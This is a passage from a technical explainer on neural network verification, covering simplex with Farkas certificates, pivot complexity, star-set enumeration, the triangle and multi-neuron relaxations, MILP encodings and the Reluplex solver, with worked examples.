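The last row of the example also provides a proof that no solution exists. Written with everything on one side, it is x + y − s = 0. The bounds give

x + y − s ≤ 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5

so the left-hand side would have to be both 0 and negative. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how simplex works or trusting the program that ran it.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that every unsolvable set of linear constraints has such a proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapt it to the form that simplex uses. For any matrix A and bounds l and u, exactly one of these statements is true:

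- Some V satisfies A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- Some list of multipliers w, one for each equation, makes wᵀ·A·V negative for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The list w is a Farkas certificate. In the example, A has the single row (1, 1, −1) and w is the single number 1. The two statements cannot both be true, because A·V = 0 implies wᵀ·A·V = 0. One of them must be true, because simplex always ends with either a solution or a failing row that yields a certificate.

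With more than one equation, the multipliers specify how to combine them. Isac and colleagues give an example from a small network with inputs x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. If both its ReLUs are active, the query includes b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = b₁, b₂ = −2f₁ and b₂ ≥ 0. The certificate assigns these multipliers:

- −2 to x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- −2 to b₁ − f₁ = 0
- 1 to −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0

In the sum, b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The bounds make the left-hand side at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the equation cannot hold. Simplex builds every row of its tableau by multiplying the original equations by constants and adding them, so a solver can record the multipliers as it runs and return the ones that produced the failing row.

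A set of linear constraints has a short proof, which is a solution if the set is SAT and one multiplier per equation if it is UNSAT. For a ReLU query, each UNSAT certificate rules out only one choice of phases, or a group of choices that share the same conflict, so proving the whole query UNSAT may require exponentially many certificates.

### Adding and withdrawing bounds

An SMT solver usually has to check more than one set of linear constraints. In the DPLL(T) architecture, a Boolean search picks an alternative from each "or", and simplex checks whether the chosen constraints are consistent. If they are not, the search withdraws some of them and tries others. Simplex therefore has to solve a long series of problems that differ only slightly.

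Older solvers added a row to the tableau for every new constraint and deleted it when the search withdrew the constraint. Deleting a row sometimes required another pivot. Dutertre and de Moura instead put every linear expression from the formula into the tableau at the start, so only the bounds change afterwards. ReLU phases fit this scheme well because they can be written as bounds. If the tableau contains d = f − b, the active phase is b ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 0, and the inactive phase is b ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ f ≤ 0.

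To withdraw a constraint, the solver restores the previous bound and the last assignment that satisfied every bound. That assignment remains valid because removing a constraint cannot rule out a solution. The tableau does not change.

Suppose the search in the worked example replaces s ≥ 2 with s ≥ 1.2. The tableau is still y = s − x, and the last valid assignment set all three variables to 0. Since s is non-basic, the solver can update it to 1.2 directly, which makes y equal to 1.2. This is above y's bound of 1, but x can rise to lower it. One pivot gives the solution x = 0.2, y = 1 and s = 1.2, whereas starting from scratch took two pivots.

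This version also produces small explanations of conflicts, which contain only the bounds involved in the failing row. Each explanation is also minimal, meaning that removing any one bound leaves the rest consistent. Small explanations help because the Boolean search can rule out every combination that contains them. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a conflict that depends on the phases of two of them excludes a quarter of the 2³⁰⁰ phase combinations. Dutertre and de Moura reported dramatic improvements in their earlier solvers, Simplics and Yices, over a predecessor that did not produce minimal explanations.

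Solvers can also derive new bounds from a row without pivoting. In the worked example, s = x + y with x ≤ 0.5 and y ≤ 1 implies s ≤ 1.5, which contradicts s ≥ 2. This method does not find every conflict, but it takes little computation. In experiments with Simplics, it worked better than either no derivation or a complete method that used pivots.

Dutertre and de Moura tested their solver on 1,343 benchmark problems in real and integer arithmetic, with a limit of one hour each. It failed on 62 of them, while the best of the older general-purpose solvers failed on 229. They credited the improvement to fast backtracking, simplifying the equations before the search, and deriving bounds. These were general SMT problems, so the result supports the solver's design but does not show how large a neural network it can handle.

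### Strict inequalities

The algorithm places variables exactly on their bounds, which a strict inequality such as s > 1 does not allow. Strict inequalities arise in verification; for example, the negation of "the output never exceeds 0.5" is y > 0.5.

Dutertre and de Moura replace s > 1 with s ≥ 1 + δ, where δ stands for a positive number too small to matter in any other comparison. The solver never needs to choose a value for δ during the search. It stores each number c + kδ as the pair (c, k) and compares two numbers by c first, then by k if their c values are equal.

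With x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1 and s > 1, the two pivots from the worked example give x = 0.5, y = 0.5 + δ and s = 1 + δ. These values satisfy all the bounds, so the constraints are SAT. The solver then replaces δ with a small enough ordinary number, such as 0.1, giving x = 0.5, y = 0.6 and s = 1.1. If the strict inequality is s > 1.5, the same pivots give y = 1 + δ. This exceeds y's upper bound of 1, and no other variable in the row can change to lower it, so the answer is UNSAT. The non-strict version, s ≥ 1.5, has the solution x = 0.5, y = 1.

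### Why the search ends

Repairing one bound can break another, so the solver might return to an earlier state and repeat the same pivots forever. Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and having the solver always choose the first one that qualifies. The solver then never repeats a division of the variables into basic and non-basic, and because there are only finitely many divisions, the search must end.

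Bland's rule guarantees an answer but often takes many pivots to reach it. According to King and colleagues, SMT solvers therefore start with a faster heuristic that does not guarantee termination, such as choosing the non-basic variable that appears in the fewest rows. The solvers switch to Bland's rule once the number of pivots passes a limit.

The difficulty comes partly from the lack of an objective. In optimisation, a pivot that strictly improves the objective cannot be part of a cycle. King and colleagues restore this measure of progress by minimising the sum of infeasibilities, the total amount by which variables break their bounds. In the worked example, this sum falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to its minimum of 0.5. Their method never increases the sum, which the standard SMT version may do. Their solver performed about as well as the standard one on most benchmarks and noticeably better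 on some that required many pivots.

Machine-checked proofs of termination and correctness also exist. *Extending a Verified Simplex Algorithm* (Thiemann, 2018) builds on a formal proof of Dutertre and de Moura's algorithm. The extension returns the conflicting constraints and lets a search add and withdraw constraints.

### How many pivots it takes

A search that must end can still take far too long. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programmes on which a standard form of simplex needs exponentially many pivots. With d variables and a small constant ε, the constraints are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and

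εxⱼ₋₁ ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 − εxⱼ₋₁ for j = 2, …, d

and the goal is to maximise the last variable. The solutions form a slightly squashed cube. When simplex optimises, each pivot moves along an edge from one corner of the region to another. For d = 2 and ε = ¼, the corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). A single edge leads from (0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 1). Bland's rule, however, moves x₁ first because it comes first in the order, and it then visits all four corners. Every extra variable doubles the number of corners, so d variables require 2ᵈ − 1 pivots. For d = 50, that is more than 10¹⁵.

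For almost every major pivot rule, researchers have since found problems that require exponentially many pivots. But *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that in practice the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Some classes of problems have better guarantees. For instance, *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes* (2026) shows that polynomially many pivots suffice if every coordinate of every corner of the region is 0 or 1.

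Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, offers a more general explanation. An adversary chooses the worst possible linear programme, and then random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ slightly changes every number in it. If the expected number of pivots is then small, the bad cases must depend on a precise arrangement of numbers that is unlikely to arise by chance. Spielman and Teng proved a bound of about σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, which is enormous but polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of inequalities n and 1/σ.

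Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). Making the noise a hundred times smaller multiplies this bound by 10, whereas it multiplied the original one by 10⁶⁰. They also proved that no pivot rule can have a bound that depends much less on σ. Their method starts with a random objective, gradually changes it to the real one, and follows the best corner as it changes. The random starting objective makes the improved bound possible.

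Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that smoothed analysis explains how simplex performs in practice. In most real linear programmes, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, but the noise that smoothed analysis adds makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero coefficients, the Klee–Minty example still takes exponentially many pivots under Bland's rule. Smoothed analysis also predicts that noisier data are easier to handle, whereas software manuals advise users to supply coefficients as precisely as possible. The objection about zeros clearly applies to neural networks, since noise in the zero coefficients would add connections the network does not have.

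Bach and colleagues therefore analyse a version of simplex closer to what commercial software runs. Such solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶, and they deliberately shift the bounds or the objective by random amounts of similar size. Bach and colleagues prove that the expected number of pivots is polynomial when the bounds are randomly shifted and the data is sensibly scaled, even without noise in the coefficients. The proof still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen for mathematical convenience.

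None of these theorems covers simplex as SMT solvers use it, with no objective function and Bland's rule as a fallback. A solver that works with exact fractions and allows no constraint violations does not meet the assumptions of the newer analysis either. The evidence that simplex is fast for verification remains mostly empirical.

### Interior-point methods and restarts

Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programmes around 1980, and Narendra Karmarkar followed in 1984 with an interior-point method, the type that competes with simplex today. Interior-point methods travel through the inside of the region instead of along its edges. They replace the bounds l ≤ x ≤ u with a penalty

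−μ[log(x − l) + log(u − x)]

which grows without limit as x approaches either bound. The method repeatedly takes steps that reduce the objective plus this penalty, while it shrinks μ towards 0. The successive points stay near a curve called the central path, which leads to a solution.

For a single large linear programme, this can be the better choice. But a verifier that splits cases solves thousands of related programmes, and simplex can reuse its work from one to the next. *Robustifying networks for flow problems against edge failure* (2025) explains that, when there is an objective and a tightened inequality rules out the old solution, the dual simplex method can start from the old tableau and repair the broken bounds. Solvers for problems with integer variables split cases in a similar way, and *A Unifying Complexity-Certification Framework for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2025) calls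 it standard for them to start each new case from the solution of the previous one.

Such a warm start usually saves time, but not always. *Learning Warm Starts for the Simplex Method from Measured Solver Cost* (2026) constructs problems where a warm start needs only a small fraction of the usual number of pivots but still takes longer overall. Each pivot involves solving a system of equations, and these systems become much slower to solve along the warm path.

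Interior-point methods have a more basic problem with warm starts. The solution to the previous case usually lies on or very near some of its bounds, where the penalty is steepest. The slope of a bound's logarithmic term is 2μ at a distance of 0.5 from the bound, but 1,000,000μ at a distance of 10⁻⁶. *Not All Warm Starts Help* (2026) describes how the first steps from such a point mainly lead back into the interior instead of towards the new solution. A case split can also put the old point outside the new region, for example if f was 0.3 and the new case requires f = 0.

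A good starting point must therefore be close to both the new solution and the central path (*A warmstarting technique for general conic optimization in interior point methods*, 2025). Researchers have tried relaxing the bounds, shifting them, and mixing the old solution with a point deep in the interior. *HALO-LP* (2026) still describes warm starts as a challenge for interior point methods, and proposes an algorithm whose intermediate points may leave the interior.

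## When simplex alone is enough

Simplex alone can settle a verification query if three conditions hold. The input set must be a polyhedron, meaning that a conjunction of linear constraints defines it. The negated property must also be a conjunction of linear constraints. Finally, every ReLU must stay in one phase over the whole input set, so that the equation f = b or f = 0 can replace it.

The small network meets the last condition if its input runs from 0.2 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. The left ReLU is then always active, the right one is always inactive, and the network reduces to y = x. Each query can be decided with one LP. Query A becomes x ≥ 0.5, which has a solution, and query B becomes x ≥ x + 0.5, which has none.

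If the input set is a box, a verifier can check the phases of the ReLUs in the first hidden layer without an LP. Suppose a ReLU has input b = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 3, and x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The smallest value of b is 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the ReLU is always active. With a bias of 1 instead of 3, b would range from −1 to 4 and the ReLU would be unstable, meaning that its bounds allow both phases. If no ReLU in the layer is unstable, the inputs to the next layer are also affine functions of x, and the same calculation works there.

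### Input sets and properties that fit

Two of the three distances discussed earlier give a polyhedral input set. Limiting the largest change to any input gives an ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, and limiting the sum of the absolute changes gives an ℓ1 ball. Limiting the Euclidean distance gives an ℓ2 ball, whose curved surface no finite list of linear constraints can describe.

A verifier can enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, where n is the number of inputs. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, the factor is 28. An UNSAT answer for the box still proves the property for the ball, but the box also contains many images outside the ball, any of which can violate the property.

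No LP is needed if every phase is fixed over the ball and the query has a single output constraint. The minimum of a·x over a ball with centre c and radius ε is a·c − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. With a = (3, 4), c = 0 and ε = 1, the minimum is −5 over the ball and −7 over the enclosing box. For networks with unstable ReLUs, Chiu and colleagues derive bounds from semidefinite constraints that keep more of the ball's shape. On five image classifiers, their method raised verified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and proven robust, by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

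One LP is not enough when the output constraints of the negated property contain an "or". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that robustness queries in this annual competition for verification tools test whether any other class can win. With ten classes, such a query is a disjunction of nine alternatives. An LP can contain only one of them, so the verifier solves nine LPs, one for each wrong class. Query B has two output constraints, but they are joined by "and", so they fit into one LP.

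### A polyhedron for each activation pattern

Even when some ReLUs are unstable, the network is affine on each part of the input set where no phase changes. An activation pattern assigns one phase to every ReLU. In the first layer, each b is an affine function of x, so requiring b ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0 imposes a linear inequality on x. With these phases fixed, the layer's outputs are also affine functions of x, and so is each b in the second layer. The same argument then applies to every later layer. The inputs that produce a given pattern therefore form a polyhedron, which may be empty, and the network is a single affine map on it.

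In the small network, the pattern "left active, right inactive" gives the region from 0 to 1, and the reverse gives the region from −1 to 0. The other two patterns occur only at x = 0, where the two regions meet.

Many patterns do not occur at all. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer changes phase along a line, and three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, although three ReLUs have eight patterns. With n inputs the boundaries are hyperplanes, the equivalent of lines in n dimensions. Let R(k, n) be the largest number of regions that k of them can create. The first k − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most R(k − 1, n − 1) pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Hence

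R(k, n) = R(k − 1, n) + R(k − 1, n − 1)

and working this out from R(0, n) = 1 gives a sum of binomial coefficients:

R(k, n) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

For one layer of 50 ReLUs on 5 inputs, the size of the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

There are 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so at most one in 475 million has a region. The bound is this low only because there are few inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵏ, so the bound doesn't rule out any patterns for a layer of 50 ReLUs that reads a 784-pixel image.

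Each further layer can cut every existing region again. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, this gives a bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too large to enumerate. The input constraints of a real query usually leave far fewer patterns. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, counted 338,600 for one ACAS Xu property. For another, whose input set is the entire input space, their program explored hundreds of millions before it found a violation.

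There is also a theoretical reason to expect fewer regions than in the worst case. *SyReNN* (2021) cites a proof by Hanin and Rolnick that the expected number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the weights are random, as they are before training. The proof does not cover trained weights.

### Enumerating regions with star sets

If there are few enough regions, a program can visit them all and solve LPs for each. The tools nnenum and NNV do this by pushing the whole input set through the network and splitting it wherever a ReLU can take either phase. The method is called exact reachability because it computes the exact set of possible outputs.

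Both tools store each piece as a star set, which is the set of points c + Gα for every α in a polytope P (a bounded polyhedron), where c is the centre and G is a matrix. An affine layer with weights W and bias d turns c into Wc + d and G into WG, and leaves P unchanged, so it needs only matrix multiplication. Mapping a polytope stored as a list of inequalities is much slower because, as *NNV* (2020) explains, the program must repeatedly convert between the polytope's faces and its corners. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that star sets were over 70 times faster than such polytopes in Tran and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu.

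Star sets also make it easy to add a linear constraint. Substituting c + Gα for the point turns the constraint into one on α, which joins the list that defines P. At each ReLU, the program finds the smallest and largest value of its input b over the current star set, if necessary by solving two LPs. There are three cases:

- If b is never negative, the set stays as it is.
- If b is never positive, the program sets that coordinate to 0.
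- If b can have either sign, the program makes two copies of the set. It adds b ≥ 0 to one copy, and it adds b ≤ 0 to the other and sets the coordinate to 0.

Each star set that reaches the output corresponds to one activation pattern, and a final LP checks whether it contains a violation.

In the small network, α is the input x, and P is the interval from −1 to 1. The first layer produces the points (α, −α). The program splits the set at the left ReLU. The right ReLU causes no further split, because the sign of −α is fixed in each copy. In the copy with α ≥ 0, −α is never positive, so the result is (α, 0) and the output is α. In the copy with α ≤ 0, the result is (0, −α) and the output is −α.

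Query B now takes two LPs, one for each star set. Both are infeasible because y = x and y = −x lead to the same contradictions as in the first section, so the query is UNSAT. For query A, the first star set contains α = 0.5, which is the input of a counterexample.

Bak and colleagues made the method faster mainly by avoiding LPs. Their program keeps one sample point from each star set. If b is positive at that point, the program only has to find the minimum of b. It also replaces P with a box that contains it and bounds b quickly using the same kind of sum as in the first layer. If these bounds fix the sign, no LP is needed. On 180 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of ten minutes each, a basic version that searched depth-first solved about 120, and adding the sample point and the box raised this to about 145. The final version, with 12 threads on a laptop, solved all 180. On the property with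 338,600 patterns, it was about 150 times faster than NNV, which explored the same number of patterns, so the time spent on each region matters as well as the number of regions.

Enumeration wastes effort when a property holds by a wide margin. For example, the ACAS Xu property from the first section limits a score to 1500, and the score stays far below that limit. Neurify, which starts from coarse estimates of the output, therefore proved the property faster than nnenum, which visited every region. NNV now tries approximate methods before its exact one. According to Ladner and colleagues, it came fifth of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. nnenum came eleventh, partly because it entered only 12 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track.

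### The triangle relaxation

An LP can also cover both phases of a ReLU at once, if it replaces the ReLU's graph with a larger convex set. Suppose the input b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph then consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners, and its sides give three linear constraints:

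f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities give the lower sides of the triangle, and the third gives the upper side, which is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 1, the third inequality is f ≤ (b + 1)/2, so at b = 0 the relaxation allows any f from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0. The triangle has area −lu/2, so tighter bounds shrink it. For example, reducing u from 1 to 0.1 with l fixed makes the area ten times smaller.

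Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues show that it is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately and uses only the bounds on its input. Many faster tools replace the two lower sides with a single line f ≥ sb, where the slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this as the standard relaxation in leading verifiers, which tune s to improve the result. With one line above and one below, a tool can bound the output layer by layer without solving an LP.

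An UNSAT result from the relaxed LP still proves that no counterexample exists, as with the linear bounds on the sigmoid in the first section, and here the LP's Farkas certificate documents the proof. A solution to the relaxed LP is only a candidate counterexample, which must be checked by running its input through the network.

Query A can produce both outcomes. Simplex might return x = 0.8 with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0, which the triangles allow. The value of f₁ is wrong, but running the network on 0.8 gives y = 0.8, so x = 0.8 is a genuine counterexample. Simplex might also return x = 0 with f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0. The network's output at 0 is 0, so x = 0 is not a counterexample, and the query remains undecided even though it is SAT.

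### Query B with one relaxed LP, and with several

With bounds of −1 and 1, the relaxation of the small network includes

f₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these gives y ≤ 1, and the lower sides give y ≥ |x|. The relaxed network can therefore produce any y between |x| and 1. Query B requires y ≥ |x| + 0.5, and x = 0, y = 1 satisfies this, with f₁ = f₂ = 0.5. The original network outputs 0 at x = 0, so this solution is spurious.

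The relaxed LP can still narrow the bounds on x. Since y is at most 1 and must be at least x + 0.5, x can be at most 0.5. By symmetry, x is at least −0.5. A verifier can find these limits by maximising and minimising x in the relaxed LP. It then draws smaller triangles for the narrower bounds and repeats the process.

| Bounds on x | Largest y in the relaxation | What query B then implies |
|---|---|---|
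| −1 to 1 | 1 | x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | x = 0 |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 is impossible |

The second round removes the false solution, and the third proves the query UNSAT. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a solver that repeats such steps until it reaches a contradiction or the bounds stop improving. The paper reports no experiments.

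Tightening took five LPs, four for the bounds and one for the contradiction, whereas the star sets took two exact LPs, one for each sign of x. The difference grows as the margin shrinks. If query B required y ≥ x + 0.01 and y ≥ −x + 0.01, each round would move the bounds by only 0.01, so tightening would take about a hundred rounds, while two exact LPs would still be enough.

The tightening also relies on the output constraints. Bounds computed from the input set alone would stay at −1 and 1, because the network reaches both values. No convex relaxation of the network can exclude query B's false solution (0, 1) either. The network produces the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and any convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint, (0, 1).

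### How loose the relaxation is in practice

Salman and colleagues measured how much precision the triangle relaxation loses on image classifiers. They computed the best possible bounds for every neuron by solving separate LPs, then solved one LP per wrong class. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

One test estimated the robust error, the share of test images for which some allowed change causes a misclassification. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ordinary training on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and each pixel could change by up to 0.02. An exact solver with a limit of one hour per image placed the robust error between 10.16% and 13.48%. The relaxation guaranteed only that it was at most 26.41%, which is at least about twice the true value. A method that approximates the same LPs with much less computation gave a bound of 35.11%.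 Solving the LPs to the optimum tightened the bound, but most of the gap to the true value remained.

The result was much better for a network trained to be easy to verify with this relaxation. With changes of up to 0.1, its robust error was exactly 14.45%, and the relaxation gave 17.24%. But this training also raised the error on unmodified images to 4.09%, compared with 2.05% for the ordinary network.

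They also looked for the largest change per pixel that they could prove harmless. For MNIST networks trained without this relaxation, the proven limit was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change that an attack program found. This comparison used only ten images, and part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller harmful changes.

On ACAS Xu, NNV's approximate mode uses a single star set and never splits it. Bak and colleagues found that it could verify only 68 of their 180 instances, though in some of the others the property was false, so no method could have proved it. *NNV* reports that, for one property on all 45 networks, the exact method settled every case in 1,371 seconds, while the approximate mode took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided.

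### Tighter relaxations

Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, but it applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately over the interval of its input b. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating one ReLU at a time, by considering the values that feed into b as well as b itself. Take f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle gives

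f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2

which allows f = 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the true value is 0. But f ≤ x₁ + 1 and f ≤ x₂ + 1 are also valid, and the second forces f to be 0 at that point. The triangle's constraint is just the average of these two. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so a solver adds them only as it needs them.

Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several ReLUs together. In the small network, f₁ − f₂ always equals x. The separate triangles don't enforce this, so at x = 0 they allow f₁ − f₂ to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A joint relaxation can include the equation f₁ − f₂ = x, which removes the error.

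Computing joint constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute them only for a few neurons, which they choose with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split cases. Adding their method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries and reduced its running time by 17%. They tested the method only on fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

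Another remedy is to add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some false ones violate. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses them alongside bounds computed quickly on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reuses inequalities that a verifier has already derived to shrink the input region and tighten the bounds on individual neurons, much as the bounds on x shrank in query B.

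No convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time is exact for every network, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this and gives a two-input network as an example. Its first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the outputs u₁ and u₂. The true minimum is 1, but any convex relaxation of the first layer includes (1, 1), where the expression is 0.

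They show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not solve the problem. One way to recover exact answers is to divide the input set into convex pieces and relax the network on each piece. Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations can need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones. For query B, the triangle relaxation needs two pieces, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.

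## Case splits on ReLUs, from SMT solvers to Reluplex and Marabou

When a relaxed LP leaves a query undecided, a verifier can do a case split on an unstable ReLU, replacing the query with two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. A solution to either new query solves the original, and if both are UNSAT, so is the original. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, only an LP remains, so repeated splitting always leads to an answer. But it can produce exponentially many LPs, and solvers differ mainly in how much work they do between splits to keep that number down.

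### A Boolean search that calls simplex

The most direct way to organise the splits is to give the disjunctions to an ordinary SMT solver. In the name of its DPLL(T) architecture, DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised a search method for formulas with only true-or-false variables, and T stands for the theory, here linear real arithmetic.

Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable p, which is true if the ReLU is active:

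- If p is true, then b ≥ 0 and f = b.
- If p is false, then b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

The solver then repeats three steps:

1. The Boolean search chooses true or false for every p without violating any clause it has collected. If no choice is left, the query is UNSAT.
2. Simplex checks the linear constraints that belong to these choices, together with the rest of the query. If they have a solution, the query is SAT.
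3. Otherwise the solver adds a clause that forbids the choices responsible for the conflict, and returns to step 1.

On query B, simplex runs four times:

| Call | Left ReLU | Right ReLU | Output | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | y = 0 | not p₁ or not p₂ |
| 2 | active | inactive | y = x | not p₁ or p₂ |
| 3 | inactive | active | y = −x | p₁ or not p₂ |
| 4 | inactive | inactive | y = 0 | p₁ or p₂ |

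The clauses also force some choices. After the first call, p₁ can stay true only if p₂ is false, so the search sets p₂ to false without guessing. After the fourth call, the clauses exclude every combination and the solver returns UNSAT. On query A, the same search stops at the second call, where y = x has the solution x = 0.5.

With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ combinations. A conflict that involves only a few phases rules out many of them at once, but some queries have no such conflicts. Take a network with k inputs between −1 and 1 that computes

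y = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₖ|

using two ReLUs per input, so that n = 2k. The query y ≥ k + 0.5 is UNSAT because no term exceeds 1. To detect this, simplex needs an upper limit on every f, and in this encoding an f gets an upper limit only from its phase. Every conflict therefore involves all n phases and rules out just one combination. With ten inputs, the solver calls simplex 2²⁰ times, or 1,048,576. The triangle relaxation limits each term to 1, so it refutes the same query with a single LP.

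Katz and colleagues report that such exponential behaviour also occurs in practice, and that the approach works only for very small networks. Starting in 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had tried it on sigmoid networks. They replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation, ran an SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. Their largest networks had 20 hidden neurons. Ehlers's 2017 tool Planet combined a Boolean search with his triangle relaxation, so solving an LP could rule out a partial choice of phases before the search had fixed the rest.

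### Binary variables in place of "or"

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) extends linear programming by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. It has no "or", but a variable z that must be 0 or 1 can do the same job. For a ReLU whose input b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ uz
- f ≤ b − l(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last constraint becomes f ≤ b, which together with f ≥ b gives f = b. If z = 0, the third constraint becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0. In each case, the remaining upper limit has no effect because the bounds on b already imply it.

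MILP solvers use branch and bound. They first solve the LP in which z may take any value from 0 to 1. If z comes out as a fraction, they split the problem into one with z = 0 and one with z = 1, which is a case split on the ReLU. The LP at each step is the triangle relaxation in another form. As z grows, the limit uz rises and the limit b − l(1 − z) falls. They meet at z = (b − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(b − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle.

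For query B, the first LP returns the false solution x = 0, y = 1 with both z's equal to ½. Setting z₁ = 1 makes the left ReLU active and restricts x to [0, 1]. But if the solver keeps the old bounds on b₂, the right ReLU's triangle still allows f₂ = 0.5 at x = 0, which satisfies both output constraints. The case z₁ = 0 has the same problem, so the solver must also split on z₂ in both cases and solves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 LPs. If it recalculates the bounds after the first split, it needs only three LPs, because x ≥ 0 implies b₂ ≤ 0, which makes the right ReLU inactive.

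The initial bounds matter for the same reason. At b = 0, the relaxation lets f reach 500 with bounds of −1000 and 1000, but only 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1. When z is a whole number, both pairs of bounds describe the ReLU exactly, but the looser pair makes it much harder for the solver to reject a case early.

### Reluplex repairs before it splits

Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", keeps a ReLU's input b and output f as two separate variables and records that they form a pair, instead of turning the ReLU into an "or" at the start. The simplex part of the solver treats the two variables as unrelated, apart from the bound f ≥ 0. Ordinary simplex already lets a basic variable violate its bounds temporarily. Reluplex also lets a pair violate the equation f = ReLU(b), and repairs it later.

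The solver has four ways of dealing with a broken pair:

- If b is non-basic, it can set b to the current value of f.
- If f is non-basic, it can set f to max(b, 0).
- If the variable it wants to change is basic, it can first pivot that variable with a non-basic one from the same row.
- It can split the query into a case with b ≥ 0 and a case with b ≤ 0.

The implementation that Katz and colleagues tested always corrects violated bounds before it repairs a violated ReLU, and that repair may violate some bounds again. It counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on one only when its count reaches five, a threshold they found by experiment. If no bound or ReLU is violated, the current assignment is a solution. If the linear constraints alone have no solution, the current case is UNSAT.

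The solver always terminates because each round of simplex ends and the solver can't repair a ReLU indefinitely without splitting on it. It may still split on every ReLU, so the worst case for n ReLUs is 2ⁿ cases.

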